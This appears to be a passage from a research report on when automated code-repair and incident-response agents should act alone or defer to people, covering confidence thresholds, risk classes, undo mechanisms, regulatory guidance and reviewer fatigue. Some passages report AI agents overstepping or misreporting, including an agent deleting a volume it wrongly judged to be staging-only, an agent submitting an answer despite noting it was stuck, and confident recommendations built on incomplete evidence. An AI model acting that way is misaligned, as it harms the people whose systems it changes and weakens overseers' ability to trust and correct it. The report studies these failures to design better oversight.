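A large payment company might collect 1,500 relevant repairs in a year or two. A device manufacturer that makes 40 software repairs a year would need 750 years to collect 30,000, and both the device and the repair system would change long before then.

The loss is also hard to estimate for the highest classes. If L for the medical device could be anywhere from $2 million to $200 million, the threshold could be from 0.999 to 0.99999. A manufacturer with no record of serious failures has little basis for choosing within that range, so the 0.9999 in the table is much less precise than it looks.

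### When the system picks the wrong class

A system with accurate confidence estimates can still apply the wrong threshold. The patch that skips refunds belongs with payment code, but it adds a single null check, so a system that looked only at the changed lines might class it with the internal tool. The agent at PocketOS made a similar mistake when it guessed that deleting a volume would affect only the staging environment.

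A few misclassified repairs can greatly raise the average loss in a class. Suppose 1% of the repairs a system classifies as internal null checks are actually payment repairs. The average loss from a wrong repair in the class then rises from $1,500 to about $3,000, and the threshold should rise from 0.90 to 0.95.

A safer method is to assign the class from facts that the agent can't change, such as which database tables the repair touches and which permissions it needs. Fixed rules also misclassify some repairs. A file in a shared library may look harmless even though the payment service depends on it, so a team could give each file the highest class of any service that uses it. That would send some harmless repairs to specialists, but at these prices the extra reviews would usually be worth the money. Releasing a payment repair with a 95% chance of success loses $7,500 on average, as much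 as 25 unnecessary reviews cost at $300 each. The agent's judgement can still be useful if the system lets the agent raise a repair's class but never lower it.

### Should a person approve every high-risk repair?

Because there is so little evidence for the highest classes, a team could require a person to approve every repair in them, whatever the system's confidence. This rule doesn't require estimating L or the chance of success. The team can also enforce it through permissions, so an overconfident agent can't bypass it.

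The rule costs little when risky repairs are rare. A company that makes 20 repairs a year involving deletions or migrations would pay $10,000 to review them all, so even a flawless system could save the company at most $10,000 a year. If the company released the repairs without review and the system was right 99% of the time, it would lose an average of $200,000 a year. The classes with too few repairs to verify a high threshold are therefore often those where automation would save the least.

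A fixed rule ignores the cost of delay. Suppose a faulty program is corrupting records at a cost of $20,000 an hour, and the database specialist can't respond for three hours. A correct automatic repair would save $60,500, which is $60,000 in damage plus the $500 review. A wrong one would still cost $999,500 more than deferring. The threshold is therefore 999,500/(999,500 + 60,500), or about 0.94, instead of 0.9995. A system that was right 98% of the time should act, but the fixed rule would make it defer.

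The rule also ignores reviewers' mistakes. If the specialist gets only 97% of migrations right, the threshold is about 0.97 even without an emergency, and a system that is right 98% of the time would again do better by acting. But the company would have to know both success rates, and reliably telling 98% from 97% would take several thousand migrations handled by the system and several thousand handled by the specialist. The lack of data that limits the threshold therefore limits this objection too.

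Both objections are weaker if the rule covers only actions that staff can't reverse. In the corruption example, the system could pause the faulty program on its own and leave the specialist to repair the records. Pausing stops further damage and is easy to undo. It would interrupt some service, but probably cost the company far less than $20,000 an hour. Requiring approval is the better policy for rare, irreversible actions. Thresholds make more sense for frequent or reversible repairs, where a team can measure success and survive some failures.

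### Releasing to a few customers first

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small group of customers and watches for problems before giving it to everyone. An automatic rollback restores the old version if errors in that group exceed a set level. Together, these two measures can reduce L, and so lower the threshold, without making the patch more likely to be right.

Suppose a bad payment patch costs $150,000 if it reaches every customer and $1,500 if it reaches 1% of them, plus $200 for the rollback. If d is the chance that the first stage catches a bad patch, the average loss is:

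L = d × $1,700 + (1 − d) × $150,000

| Chance that the first stage catches a bad patch | Average loss (L) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $150,000 | 0.998 |
| 50% | $75,850 | 0.996 |
| 90% | $16,530 | 0.982 |
| 99% | $3,183 | 0.906 |

The chance of detection affects the threshold much more than the size of the first group does. With a 90% chance of detection, shrinking the group from 1% of customers to 0.1% lowers the threshold only from 0.982 to 0.980. Raising the chance of detection to 99% lowers it to 0.906. A team that already releases in stages should therefore focus on improving its monitoring.

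Monitoring that counts crashes would miss the patch that skips refunds. It would probably also miss a hole in the login system, because an attacker might not try it during the first stage, which lasts about an hour. For these faults, d may be close to zero, which would keep the threshold near 0.998.

Staging also slows down good repairs. If an outage costs $600 an hour and the first stage gives the patch to 1% of customers for an hour, the other 99% wait an extra hour for a patch that works, at a cost of $594. An automatic rollback also needs a limit on how often it can act, because it can make mistakes, as an AWS system did in October 2025 when it kept removing healthy equipment.

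### Trying a repair and undoing it

A system can act with much less confidence if it can reliably undo its changes. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to repairing cloud services. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it, and a third changes the running service to mitigate it. If the changes make things worse, an undo agent reverses them.

Before each attempt, STRATUS records the state of the service and calculates how severe the failure is:

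severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers, and a total outage counts as infinitely severe. The mitigation agent then runs up to 20 commands, and STRATUS recalculates the severity. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. In one illustration, severity starts at 12, rises to 18 while the agent moves work off a machine, and ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, a bad software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

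Chen and colleagues call this condition "transactional no-regression". Each attempt ends with severity no higher than at the start, so a series of attempts can't leave the service worse than when the failure was detected. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the service at a time and that an undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make the second assumption more realistic, STRATUS rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

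The researchers tested STRATUS on simulated failures from two benchmarks, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. On AIOpsLab it fixed nine of 13 failures (69%), compared with 46% for the next best system. On ITBench it fixed nine of 18 (50%), compared with 9% for the benchmark's own agent. The researchers also ran the AIOpsLab problems with parts of the method removed.

| Version | Failures fixed | Average time |
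|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Several attempts, no undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped very little unless STRATUS first reversed the failed attempt, presumably because each failure left more for the next attempt to fix. With only 13 problems, the 69% success rate has a 95% interval of about 42% to 87%. The ITBench result is weaker than it looks because STRATUS solved eight problems by restarting failed components, which worked because the simulated faults disappeared after a restart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix lasting faults, such as a wrong configuration setting.

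The first attempt worked only 15% of the time, far below any threshold in the earlier table. Acting can still make sense if failure costs little. In the refund outage, where a correct action saves $750, a 15% chance is worth taking if a failed attempt costs at most about $136 more than deferring. A quick, complete undo might keep the cost that low.

STRATUS has not yet been shown to do this in a live service. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, lists four similar systems with reported production use, and STRATUS isn't one of them.

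### What an undo can miss

The guarantee applies to the service's state after each attempt, so customers can still suffer during an attempt. In the example with the bad software image, severity doubled before the undo. A long attempt on a payment service could lose sales even if STRATUS later restored everything.

The guarantee also covers only what the severity score measures. STRATUS considers a failure fixed when the alert has cleared, customers' requests succeed and all the components are healthy. The patch that skips refunds could pass all three checks. The crash alert would clear and the service would answer each request without an error, so nothing would trigger an undo, even though customers wouldn't get their refunds.

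Some effects lie outside the system's control. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that one agent task may edit files, add database records, change settings and call a web service, and that each of these keeps earlier versions in its own way or not at all. It proposes labelling every change with the task that made it. To cancel a task, the system would restore saved versions where they exist and take a compensating action where they don't. Compensating for a change can be much less effective than undoing it. If a repair mistakenly sends 400 refunds twice, the company can charge those customers again, but some will have spent the money and others will complain.

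Later work can also make a saved copy unsafe to restore. Suppose a migration changes the format of card records at nine o'clock, customers add 300 cards by ten, and someone then finds a mistake in the migration. Restoring the nine o'clock copy would delete those cards. GitHub faced this problem in 2018, when switching its databases back would have lost recent changes. *DART* (2026), which studies how agents recover from failed steps, concludes that saved checkpoints are necessary but not enough. The system also needs a rule for deciding whether it can reverse a step without invalidating later work that it must keep.

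Even an imperfect undo can move a repair into a lower risk class. If a company moves data to storage for 30 days instead of permanently deleting it, the average loss from a wrong deletion might fall from $1 million to $5,000. If a review costs $500, the confidence threshold would then fall from 0.9995 to 0.90. The evidence needed would fall from 6,000 failure-free repairs to 30, and building the storage is almost certainly easier than collecting the additional evidence.

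### Separate thresholds for function and security

The $150,000 loss for authentication and payment code could be an average of two very different losses. A login patch that doesn't work might cost $3,000, because customers complain within minutes. One that works but lets attackers in might cost $300,000. Let p₁ be the chance that the patch works and p₂ the chance that it opens no security hole. Releasing it is cheaper than a $300 review if:

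(1 − p₁) × $3,000 + (1 − p₂) × $300,000 < $300

One way to meet this condition is to allow at most $150 of expected loss from each kind of failure. The patch then needs more than a 0.95 chance of working and more than a 0.9995 chance of being secure.

A single confidence score would hide this difference. Suppose one patch has a 0.95 chance of working and a 0.9995 chance of being secure, and another has those probabilities reversed. If the two risks are independent, each patch has about a 95% chance of both working and being secure, but the expected loss is $300 for the first and about $15,000 for the second.

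The estimates need separate corrections too. Siddiq and colleagues asked three older models to rate their own code twice, once for whether it worked and once for whether it was secure. Expected calibration error (ECE) was larger for function with every model: 0.57 against 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.43 against 0.16 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.77 against 0.24 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. (The security figures in the paper's main results are higher, but still below those for function.)

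Even so, the models may not have been good at recognising secure code. The paper's figures imply that GPT-4o-mini gave its code an average 93% chance of working, but 36% worked, and a 54% chance of being secure, but about 14% was. Its security ratings may have been closer to the truth just because they were lower. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the security ratings, because the prompt told the models to assume that the code worked, while the researchers counted code that didn't work as insecure.

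The advantage disappeared when the models patched vulnerabilities in real projects. Gemini's ECE for security rose from 0.16 to 0.72, and GPT-4o-mini's ranged from 0.59 on PHP projects to 0.77 on Python projects. A team therefore needs outcomes from the code it plans to repair to correct the security estimates, and those outcomes may take months to appear.

### What official guidance requires

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre) is joint guidance published in May 2026 by six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends classifying an AI agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that a person approve high-impact actions in advance, and it lists system resets and the deletion of critical records among the actions that need a human check.

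The agencies recommend that system designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs approval. This would guard against an agent misclassifying its own repair. They also recommend that a person review any request to delete logs, which makes sense for repair systems because staff may need the logs to discover that a repair was wrong.

The guidance sets no numerical confidence threshold. It tells organisations to make agents stop and call a person "in uncertain scenarios", but an overconfident agent will rarely classify a scenario as uncertain. For moderate risks, the guidance suggests requiring several agents to approve an action. This requirement may add little protection if the agents share blind spots, as the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested often did.

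The guidance advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and in this respect it is stricter than the table of thresholds. Taken literally, it rules out the last three classes in the table even when a person approves each repair. If "system resets" includes restarting a service, the guidance also rules out doing that without approval, although a restart is the simplest operational repair and the kind that STRATUS used most successfully on ITBench. The agencies do recommend gradually giving agents more freedom as evaluations support it, and taking that freedom away after failures. A team could follow that advice by starting with test repairs and allowing each higher class only after collecting enough evidence.

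A medical-device regulator can approve a type of change before anyone makes it. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a manufacturer's plan for future changes to device software that uses AI. The manufacturer then needs no new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

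StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists the three parts of a predetermined change control plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their impact. Changes outside the plan still need FDA review. For a repair system, such a plan resembles a risk class with its own tests, which people approve once instead of approving each repair. A manufacturer could write a required success rate into the protocol. But unexpected crashes are hard to describe in advance, so many repairs might fall outside the plan.

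The 2025 guidance also applies only to software functions that use AI, so a patch to the ordinary code in an infusion pump would not qualify just because an AI system wrote it. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* notes that a separate draft from August 2024 extends these plans to devices without AI.

Singapore's framework for AI agents, published in January 2026, starts from a similar list of risks. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the main factors are how much error the field can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether its actions are reversible and how complex the task is. The framework's developer, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval at important points such as "high-stakes or irreversible actions". It also recommends regular audits of the people who give that approval,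 because reviewers can come to trust an automated system too much.

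## How well do people handle the cases passed to them?

Deferring a repair helps only if the person decides better than the system would have. Repair researchers were slow to study this. *Let's Talk With Developers, Not About Developers* (Winter, Nowack and colleagues, 2022) examined 260 papers on automated repair from before 2020. Only 17 included a study with people, and one of those relied on a single developer.

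### Developers given a wrong patch

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, gave real Java bugs to 40 computer science students with a median of six years' programming experience. Each student had about 30 minutes for each of four bugs. For one bug, they had only the project's tests. For the other three, they also received a patch: a correct one from the project's developers, a correct one from a repair tool, or a wrong one from a repair tool. Every patch passed the tests. The researchers didn't tell the students where a patch came from or whether it was right, but warned them that passing the tests didn't prove a bug was fixed.

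| Patch provided | Correct repair | Wrong repair that passed the tests | Repair that failed the tests | No repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Wrong, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(Nine sessions count in both of the last two rows, because the tool and the developers had written the same patch.)

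Students given a correct patch from a tool nearly always submitted a correct repair, and took about 20 minutes on average instead of 25. Of the 40 given a wrong patch, 27 submitted a wrong repair that passed the tests. Sessions with a wrong patch averaged more than 23 minutes, so the students weren't simply rushing. They did rate the wrong patches lower in quality than the correct ones. More experienced students were no better at spotting wrong patches.

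Eladawy and colleagues report that a wrong patch reduced success by 65%. That figure is the reduction in the odds of success, and it could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The success rate fell from 38% to 20%. The number of wrong repairs that passed the tests rose from 6 to 27, which is much stronger evidence of harm.

Whether showing people a tool's patches helps depends on what share of the patches are correct. On these results, showing patches would produce more correct repairs than showing none if more than about 22% of them were correct. But it would also produce more wrong repairs that pass the tests unless at least about 78% were correct. At 53%, the share that Google's strictest filters reached, correct repairs would rise from 38% to 61% of cases, and wrong repairs that pass the tests would rise from 15% to 32%.

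Engineers who know the code may be harder to mislead than students seeing it for the first time. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many AI patches that had passed a benchmark's tests. But they also rejected some human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, so this doesn't prove that they identified the incorrect patches.

### How missed errors change both thresholds

If reviewers miss a share m of wrong patches, the threshold for releasing a patch without review falls, as shown earlier. The threshold for showing a patch to a reviewer rises. With V for the value of a correct repair, H for the cost of a review, and L and p as before, showing the patch gains, on average:

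pV − H − (1 − p)mL

This is positive when:

p > (H + mL)/(V + mL)

The table uses the earlier figures of $600 for V, $150 for H and $1,500 for L.

| Wrong patches missed | Threshold for showing a patch | Threshold for releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 65% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Once reviewers miss 65% of wrong patches, the two thresholds meet and review is no longer worthwhile. The system should withhold patches below 0.71 and release those above it. The students submitted wrong repairs in 68% of the sessions with a wrong patch, so review by people like them would not be worthwhile.

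At these costs, Google's patches with a 53% success rate are worth showing to reviewers only if they miss less than about 24% of the wrong ones. A team could estimate its own reviewers' miss rate by adding patches it knows are wrong to the review queue, as long as it blocks them from reaching the live service.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion instead of checking it. The results fit this description, but the students didn't know whether a machine had written the patch, so any ready-made answer might have had the same effect.

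Alert fatigue is a loss of attention after many alerts, most of them harmless. Coding agents can cause it by repeatedly asking permission to run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If ten requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. Testing people with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to a blog post by Hyrax, people in Anthropic's test blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so fatigue made a large difference, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

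Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it published the figures to support an automated alternative to manual approval. That alternative blocked 89% of the same commands.

Asking people to approve commands can be worthwhile even if they review them inattentively, as long as each request costs little. Suppose a request takes 50 cents of an engineer's time and a dangerous command does $1,500 of damage. If people block 17% of dangerous commands, asking saves money when more than about one command in 500 is dangerous. If they block only 5%, it saves money when more than one in 150 is dangerous.

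Hyrax also reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that people think harder about one substantial decision than about a series of small ones. It doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes, because they may reject a plan when they simply prefer another approach. A repair system could ask an engineer to approve a whole service rollback once, instead of approving each of its 20 commands.

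Some reviewers have the opposite problem and feel obliged to check everything. At Meta, a tool turned reviewers' comments into suggested patches. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviewers felt responsible for checking these patches as well as the original code. Total review time rose by 3%, though this could be chance (p = 0.095). The team then collapsed the patch on the reviewer's screen, so that the reviewer could concentrate on the original change and leave the patch to the code's author.

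### When there are more patches than reviewers can handle

Reviewing 40 deferred patches a day at 15 minutes each takes ten hours. If a team has only five hours a day and still spends 15 minutes on each patch, the queue grows by 20 patches a day. After ten working days, 200 patches are waiting, and a new one takes another ten working days to reach a reviewer. The security flaw in the earlier example costs $300 for each day it stays open, so that delay would cost at least $3,000.

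The team could instead spend half as long on each patch. Suppose it used to show reviewers only the 20 best patches, of which 12 were correct, and the reviewers missed 20% of the wrong ones. It then lowers the threshold and shows 20 more, of which seven are correct. With half the time for each patch, reviewers miss 50% of the wrong ones.

| | 20 patches | 40 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Time per patch | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
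| Correct patches | 12 | 19 |
| Wrong patches that reviewers miss | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| Gain or loss before review costs | $4,800 | −$4,350 |

The miss rates are invented, but the example shows how adding weaker patches can reduce the value of reviewing the good ones. With the lower threshold, the team got seven more correct repairs for the same five hours of work but was $9,150 worse off each day.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar strain on reviewers at a software company. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes merged per engineer. By the following April, active developers averaged 44 changes a month, up from 21. The company's monthly total had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only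 half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. On these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers took on much of the work, and the share of changes they reviewed grew from 19% to 84%.

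The remaining careful reviews didn't get faster. Among changes that received a written comment from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, up from 63 hours before the increase. The company's overall times recovered only because more changes skipped this kind of review.

He et al. found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is weak evidence that lighter review is safe, because both measures can miss defects and outages. The company studied also had generous AI budgets and many new code repositories, so other companies may get different results.

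Review is less uniform in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the open-source AI repositories of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes, so AI may not explain all of the difference.

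*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source changes made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny when the contributor had little ownership of the code than when the contributor was a core member.

### What a useful handover contains

A reviewer who receives only a patch and a confidence score has to reconstruct the diagnosis before judging the repair. A better handover includes the diagnosis, the evidence for it, the alternatives the system has ruled out, its specific doubt and the deadline for a decision. For the refund crash, it might look like this:

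| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The refund code assumes that the customer's card is still on file |
| Evidence | A test that deletes the card and then requests a refund crashes the old code but not the patched code |
| Alternatives ruled out | A rollback won't help, because yesterday's version has the same fault |
| Specific doubt | Should the refund go through the original transaction or to a manual queue? |
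| Deadline | Failed refunds cost $600 an hour; without an answer by 3 p.m., the system will send them to the manual queue |

If no one responds by the deadline, the system should default to an action that staff can easily reverse. Otherwise, a risky repair could go ahead just because an engineer was too busy to respond.

Developers say they want much of this information. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 103 software practitioners. Knowing where the tool had located the fault and the fix would help them check a patch, 85% said, and 79% wanted the tests the tool had generated. When asked what other evidence they would like, respondents most often mentioned a summary of the fix and the root cause, though only ten did.

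Most respondents (71 of 103) wanted little interaction with a repair tool after giving it the initial information. Even so, 58% were willing to classify examples of a program's behaviour as right or wrong, though usually no more than ten. When a system hands a case to an engineer, it should therefore ask a question the engineer can answer in one reply, such as where a refund should go.

In the survey, 72% of respondents said they would review as many as five bad patches before losing trust or interest, but only 22% would review ten. If 11% of patches are correct, as in Google's unfiltered attempts, there is a 56% chance that the first five are all wrong. If 53% are correct, the chance is about 2%. The answers suggest that a team could lose its reviewers' trust or interest in the first week, though they describe what people expect to do, and the survey predates today's coding agents.

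The evidence passed to a reviewer can be wrong. *AutoCodeSherpa* (2025) describes a tool that explains a bug and generates tests to check whether a patch removes it. The tests rejected 105 of 245 wrong patches and 19 of 151 correct ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by only about 1.5, while a failure divides them by about 3.4. Reviewers should therefore give a failure more weight than a pass, but seeing a list of passed tests may encourage them to do the opposite.

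The order in which engineers see the information may also matter. If they answer the refund question before seeing the patch, they will already have decided that the customer must get the money. They should then be more likely to notice a patch that skips the payment.

### Do coding agents ask for missing information?

Many agents keep working when they should ask a question. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) removed details from 500 SWE-bench Verified issues and gave the full versions to a simulated user. Requiring the agents to ask questions raised their success rates by up to 74% compared with working from the shortened issues alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it achieved with the full issues.

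In a second test, the agents received either a full or a shortened issue and could choose whether to ask questions. With a neutral instruction, Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions on 44% of the shortened issues and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the full issues. Telling it that questions were critical to success reduced these rates to 18% and 3%. The same instruction led Llama 3.1 70B to ask questions on 93% of the full issues, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked any under any instruction. An operator can't assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

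The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. When the models were forced to ask questions, Qwen asked about six per issue and Sonnet 4 asked about four. Qwen could have answered some of its questions by reading the code.

The shortened issues were vague from the start, but gaps in real repairs often appear only during the work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five such gaps. One task's instructions omit the value a program should use when it can't read its input. The agent could question a simulated person, who answered only if the question addressed one of the planned gaps. The table shows the results for the programming tasks, where success means solving a task in at least one of three attempts.

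| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The agents might have higher success rates on ordinary bugs, because the researchers chose gaps that an agent couldn't fill by guessing. An agent with a 35% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in a typical task about 1.5% of the time. The share of gaps resolved is a better measure of judgement, but it is also low. Newer models have since replaced the four models tested.

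On the database tasks, Claude resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database but only 11% when it had just the task description. This is a problem for filters like Google's attempt decision, which reads the bug report but not the code. Such a filter can reject a vague report, but it will miss many gaps that become visible only once the agent starts work, so the agent also needs a way to defer midway through a repair.

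Noticing a gap also doesn't always stop a model from answering. In 45% of one category of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Unnecessary questions usually cost less than missed ones. If answering a question costs $10, each relevant question from Claude costs about $38 once the irrelevant ones are included, which is still much less than a $150 review of a patch based on a wrong guess. The benchmark may also undercount useful questions, because the simulated person treated anything outside the planned gaps as irrelevant.

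Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its results on programming tasks. If we ignore the final reward, a question is worth asking when it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap. A team for whom interruptions are more disruptive could raise the penalty to 0.3, which would raise the threshold to 50%.

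## How do repair systems in use decide when to act?

Companies that publicly describe their repair systems mostly set permissions by type of action, and they usually require a person to approve changes to live services. Some of these systems also produce confidence estimates, but the estimates mainly affect what a person sees. No company discussed below gives a minimum confidence score for its system to change a live service.

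### Confidence decides what people see

Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes a system that helps engineers find the code change behind an incident. Simple rules, such as checking who owns the affected code, first cut thousands of changes to a few hundred. A language model then reads up to 20 at a time and picks the five most likely from each batch, repeating the process until only five remain. Starting with 300 changes, this would take 15 batches in the first round, four in the second and one in the third. In tests on past incidents, the final five included the real cause 42% of the time.

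Meta's system withholds low-confidence answers. Meta calls this "sacrificing reach in favor of precision", but doesn't give the threshold or the share of answers withheld. Google's filters and Meta's patch-judging model make the same kind of decision about patches.

A newer Meta agent investigates incidents and proposes repairs. *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026) reports that the first version made confident recommendations from incomplete evidence, and engineers learned to ignore them. The agent now has to link every conclusion to a data query and its result, and it says nothing if it can't. In one incident, errors rose five minutes after a configuration change. The agent identified the change as the cause with "85% confidence" and proposed a rollback, which the on-call engineer approved after checking the evidence.

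If the 85% estimate was accurate, the agent might have done better to act alone. The threshold was 0.64 in the refund outage, where waiting for a reviewer took an hour. But Mitra reports that the agent's first hypothesis is correct only about 40% of the time, and a single estimate can't show whether the agent's confidence is higher when its hypothesis is correct.

Mitra also reports that the agent and a senior engineer, working independently, reach the same top hypothesis about 80% of the time. If both figures covered the same hypotheses, the engineers could be right at most 60% of the time, in the 40% of cases where the agent is right and the 20% where they disagree with it. The figures probably describe different stages of an investigation.

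Some products show their confidence score to the engineer, who then has to decide how much to trust it. In Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses*, the company's assistant gives a confidence of 0.91 for its diagnosis of a database problem, alongside the evidence and suggested steps.

### Permissions decide what the system may change

AWS DevOps Agent starts investigating as soon as an alarm goes off, without a prompt (InfoQ, 2026). AWS released it to all customers on March 31, 2026, but it couldn't change a customer's cloud resources until August 25. In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, Takayama (2026) tested this new ability on a demonstration service.

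The agent can make a change only if the customer's permissions allow it, AWS's list of supported actions includes it, and an operator approves that particular change. The agent then receives temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. It will not delete resources such as databases even if the operator approves, a rule that would stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

In Takayama's first test, a missing firewall rule cut off a database. The agent planned to restore the rule but couldn't, because AWS's list of permitted actions didn't include it. In the second test, a network route was missing. The list allowed the agent to add a route, so it asked for approval and did so, and the application recovered. For faults in code or configuration files, AWS describes a different process, in which the Kiro coding agent writes a fix and opens a pull request (a proposed change),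 and a developer approves it before release.

Microsoft lets customers choose whether its Azure SRE Agent needs approval before it acts. *Run Modes* describes a Review mode, in which the agent asks before it changes anything in the cloud infrastructure, and an Autonomous mode, in which it acts and then reports what it did. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test environments and routine checks.

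The defaults are less cautious than that advice. New agents start in Review mode, but each incident response plan defaults to Autonomous, and the plan's setting takes precedence. A team that accepts the plan's default could let the agent act alone in production. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails or post messages without approval unless the customer adds a separate rule.

Netflix automatically repairs some failed data-processing jobs. The Stack describes Netflix's tool Pensive, which compares error messages with a list of text patterns. If the matching rule marks the error as temporary, the scheduler runs the failed step again. Netflix later added machine learning. Parsers VC's *The Rise of Auto Remediation*, a secondhand account, reports that the combined system resolved 56% of memory errors.

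A retry is a good candidate for automation because a failed one costs little. Suppose a retry costs $5 in computing and an engineer's investigation costs $150. If the retry fails, the engineer still has to investigate, so the company has lost $5. The retry is worth trying if its chance of success is above about 3%, and at 56% it saves an average of $79. These figures assume that a second run does no harm, such as sending the same payments twice.

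Netflix's newer tool, Pensive AI, handles failures that the rules don't recognise. According to thenote.app's *Netflix TechBlog*, a summary of the company's posts, the rules diagnosed about half of all failures, while Pensive AI covers all of them. Pensive AI has less freedom to act than the rules, however, and suggests a remedy when someone asks for a deeper analysis.

A company can also limit what an agent can do by choosing its tools. Maddila and colleagues list 15 tools for the Meta agent that repairs failing tests. The agent can use them to read and search code, look up earlier changes, run tests and edit files. None of them merges a patch into the main code, so a person has to merge it however confident the agent is.

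### Kiro's overnight investigations

The team that runs the servers behind Kiro, the Amazon product whose role in a December 2025 outage is disputed, uses the same agent to investigate its own incidents. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) is the company's own account of this work.

At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off because a model's responses were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a program that watches the ticket queue started an agent. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, narrowing the cause to a software bug or a capacity problem. It also recommended a next step and gave the supporting evidence. The on-call engineer read this and decided what to do.

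The agent works from 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation. It first reads only an index of them, then the full playbook that matches the ticket. It can query logs, tickets and software releases, and it has read-only access to the company's AWS accounts. Every claim it posts links to the query that produced it, so an engineer can check the diagnosis without repeating the whole investigation.

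Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. Somarouthu treats these as safe and says the team can put controls on the rest. But the percentage is a poor measure of risk, because a single call can cause serious damage. An agent that made 999 read-only calls and one that deleted a database would score 99.9%. The read-only credentials are better protection, because they limit what any call can do to the accounts.

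When a judgement is ambiguous, the system queries models from three providers, and if they disagree, the agent gathers more evidence. This is sensible because at least one of the incompatible answers must be wrong, and looking further takes only some computing and a few minutes. Agreement would be a weak reason to act, since the models may make the same mistakes.

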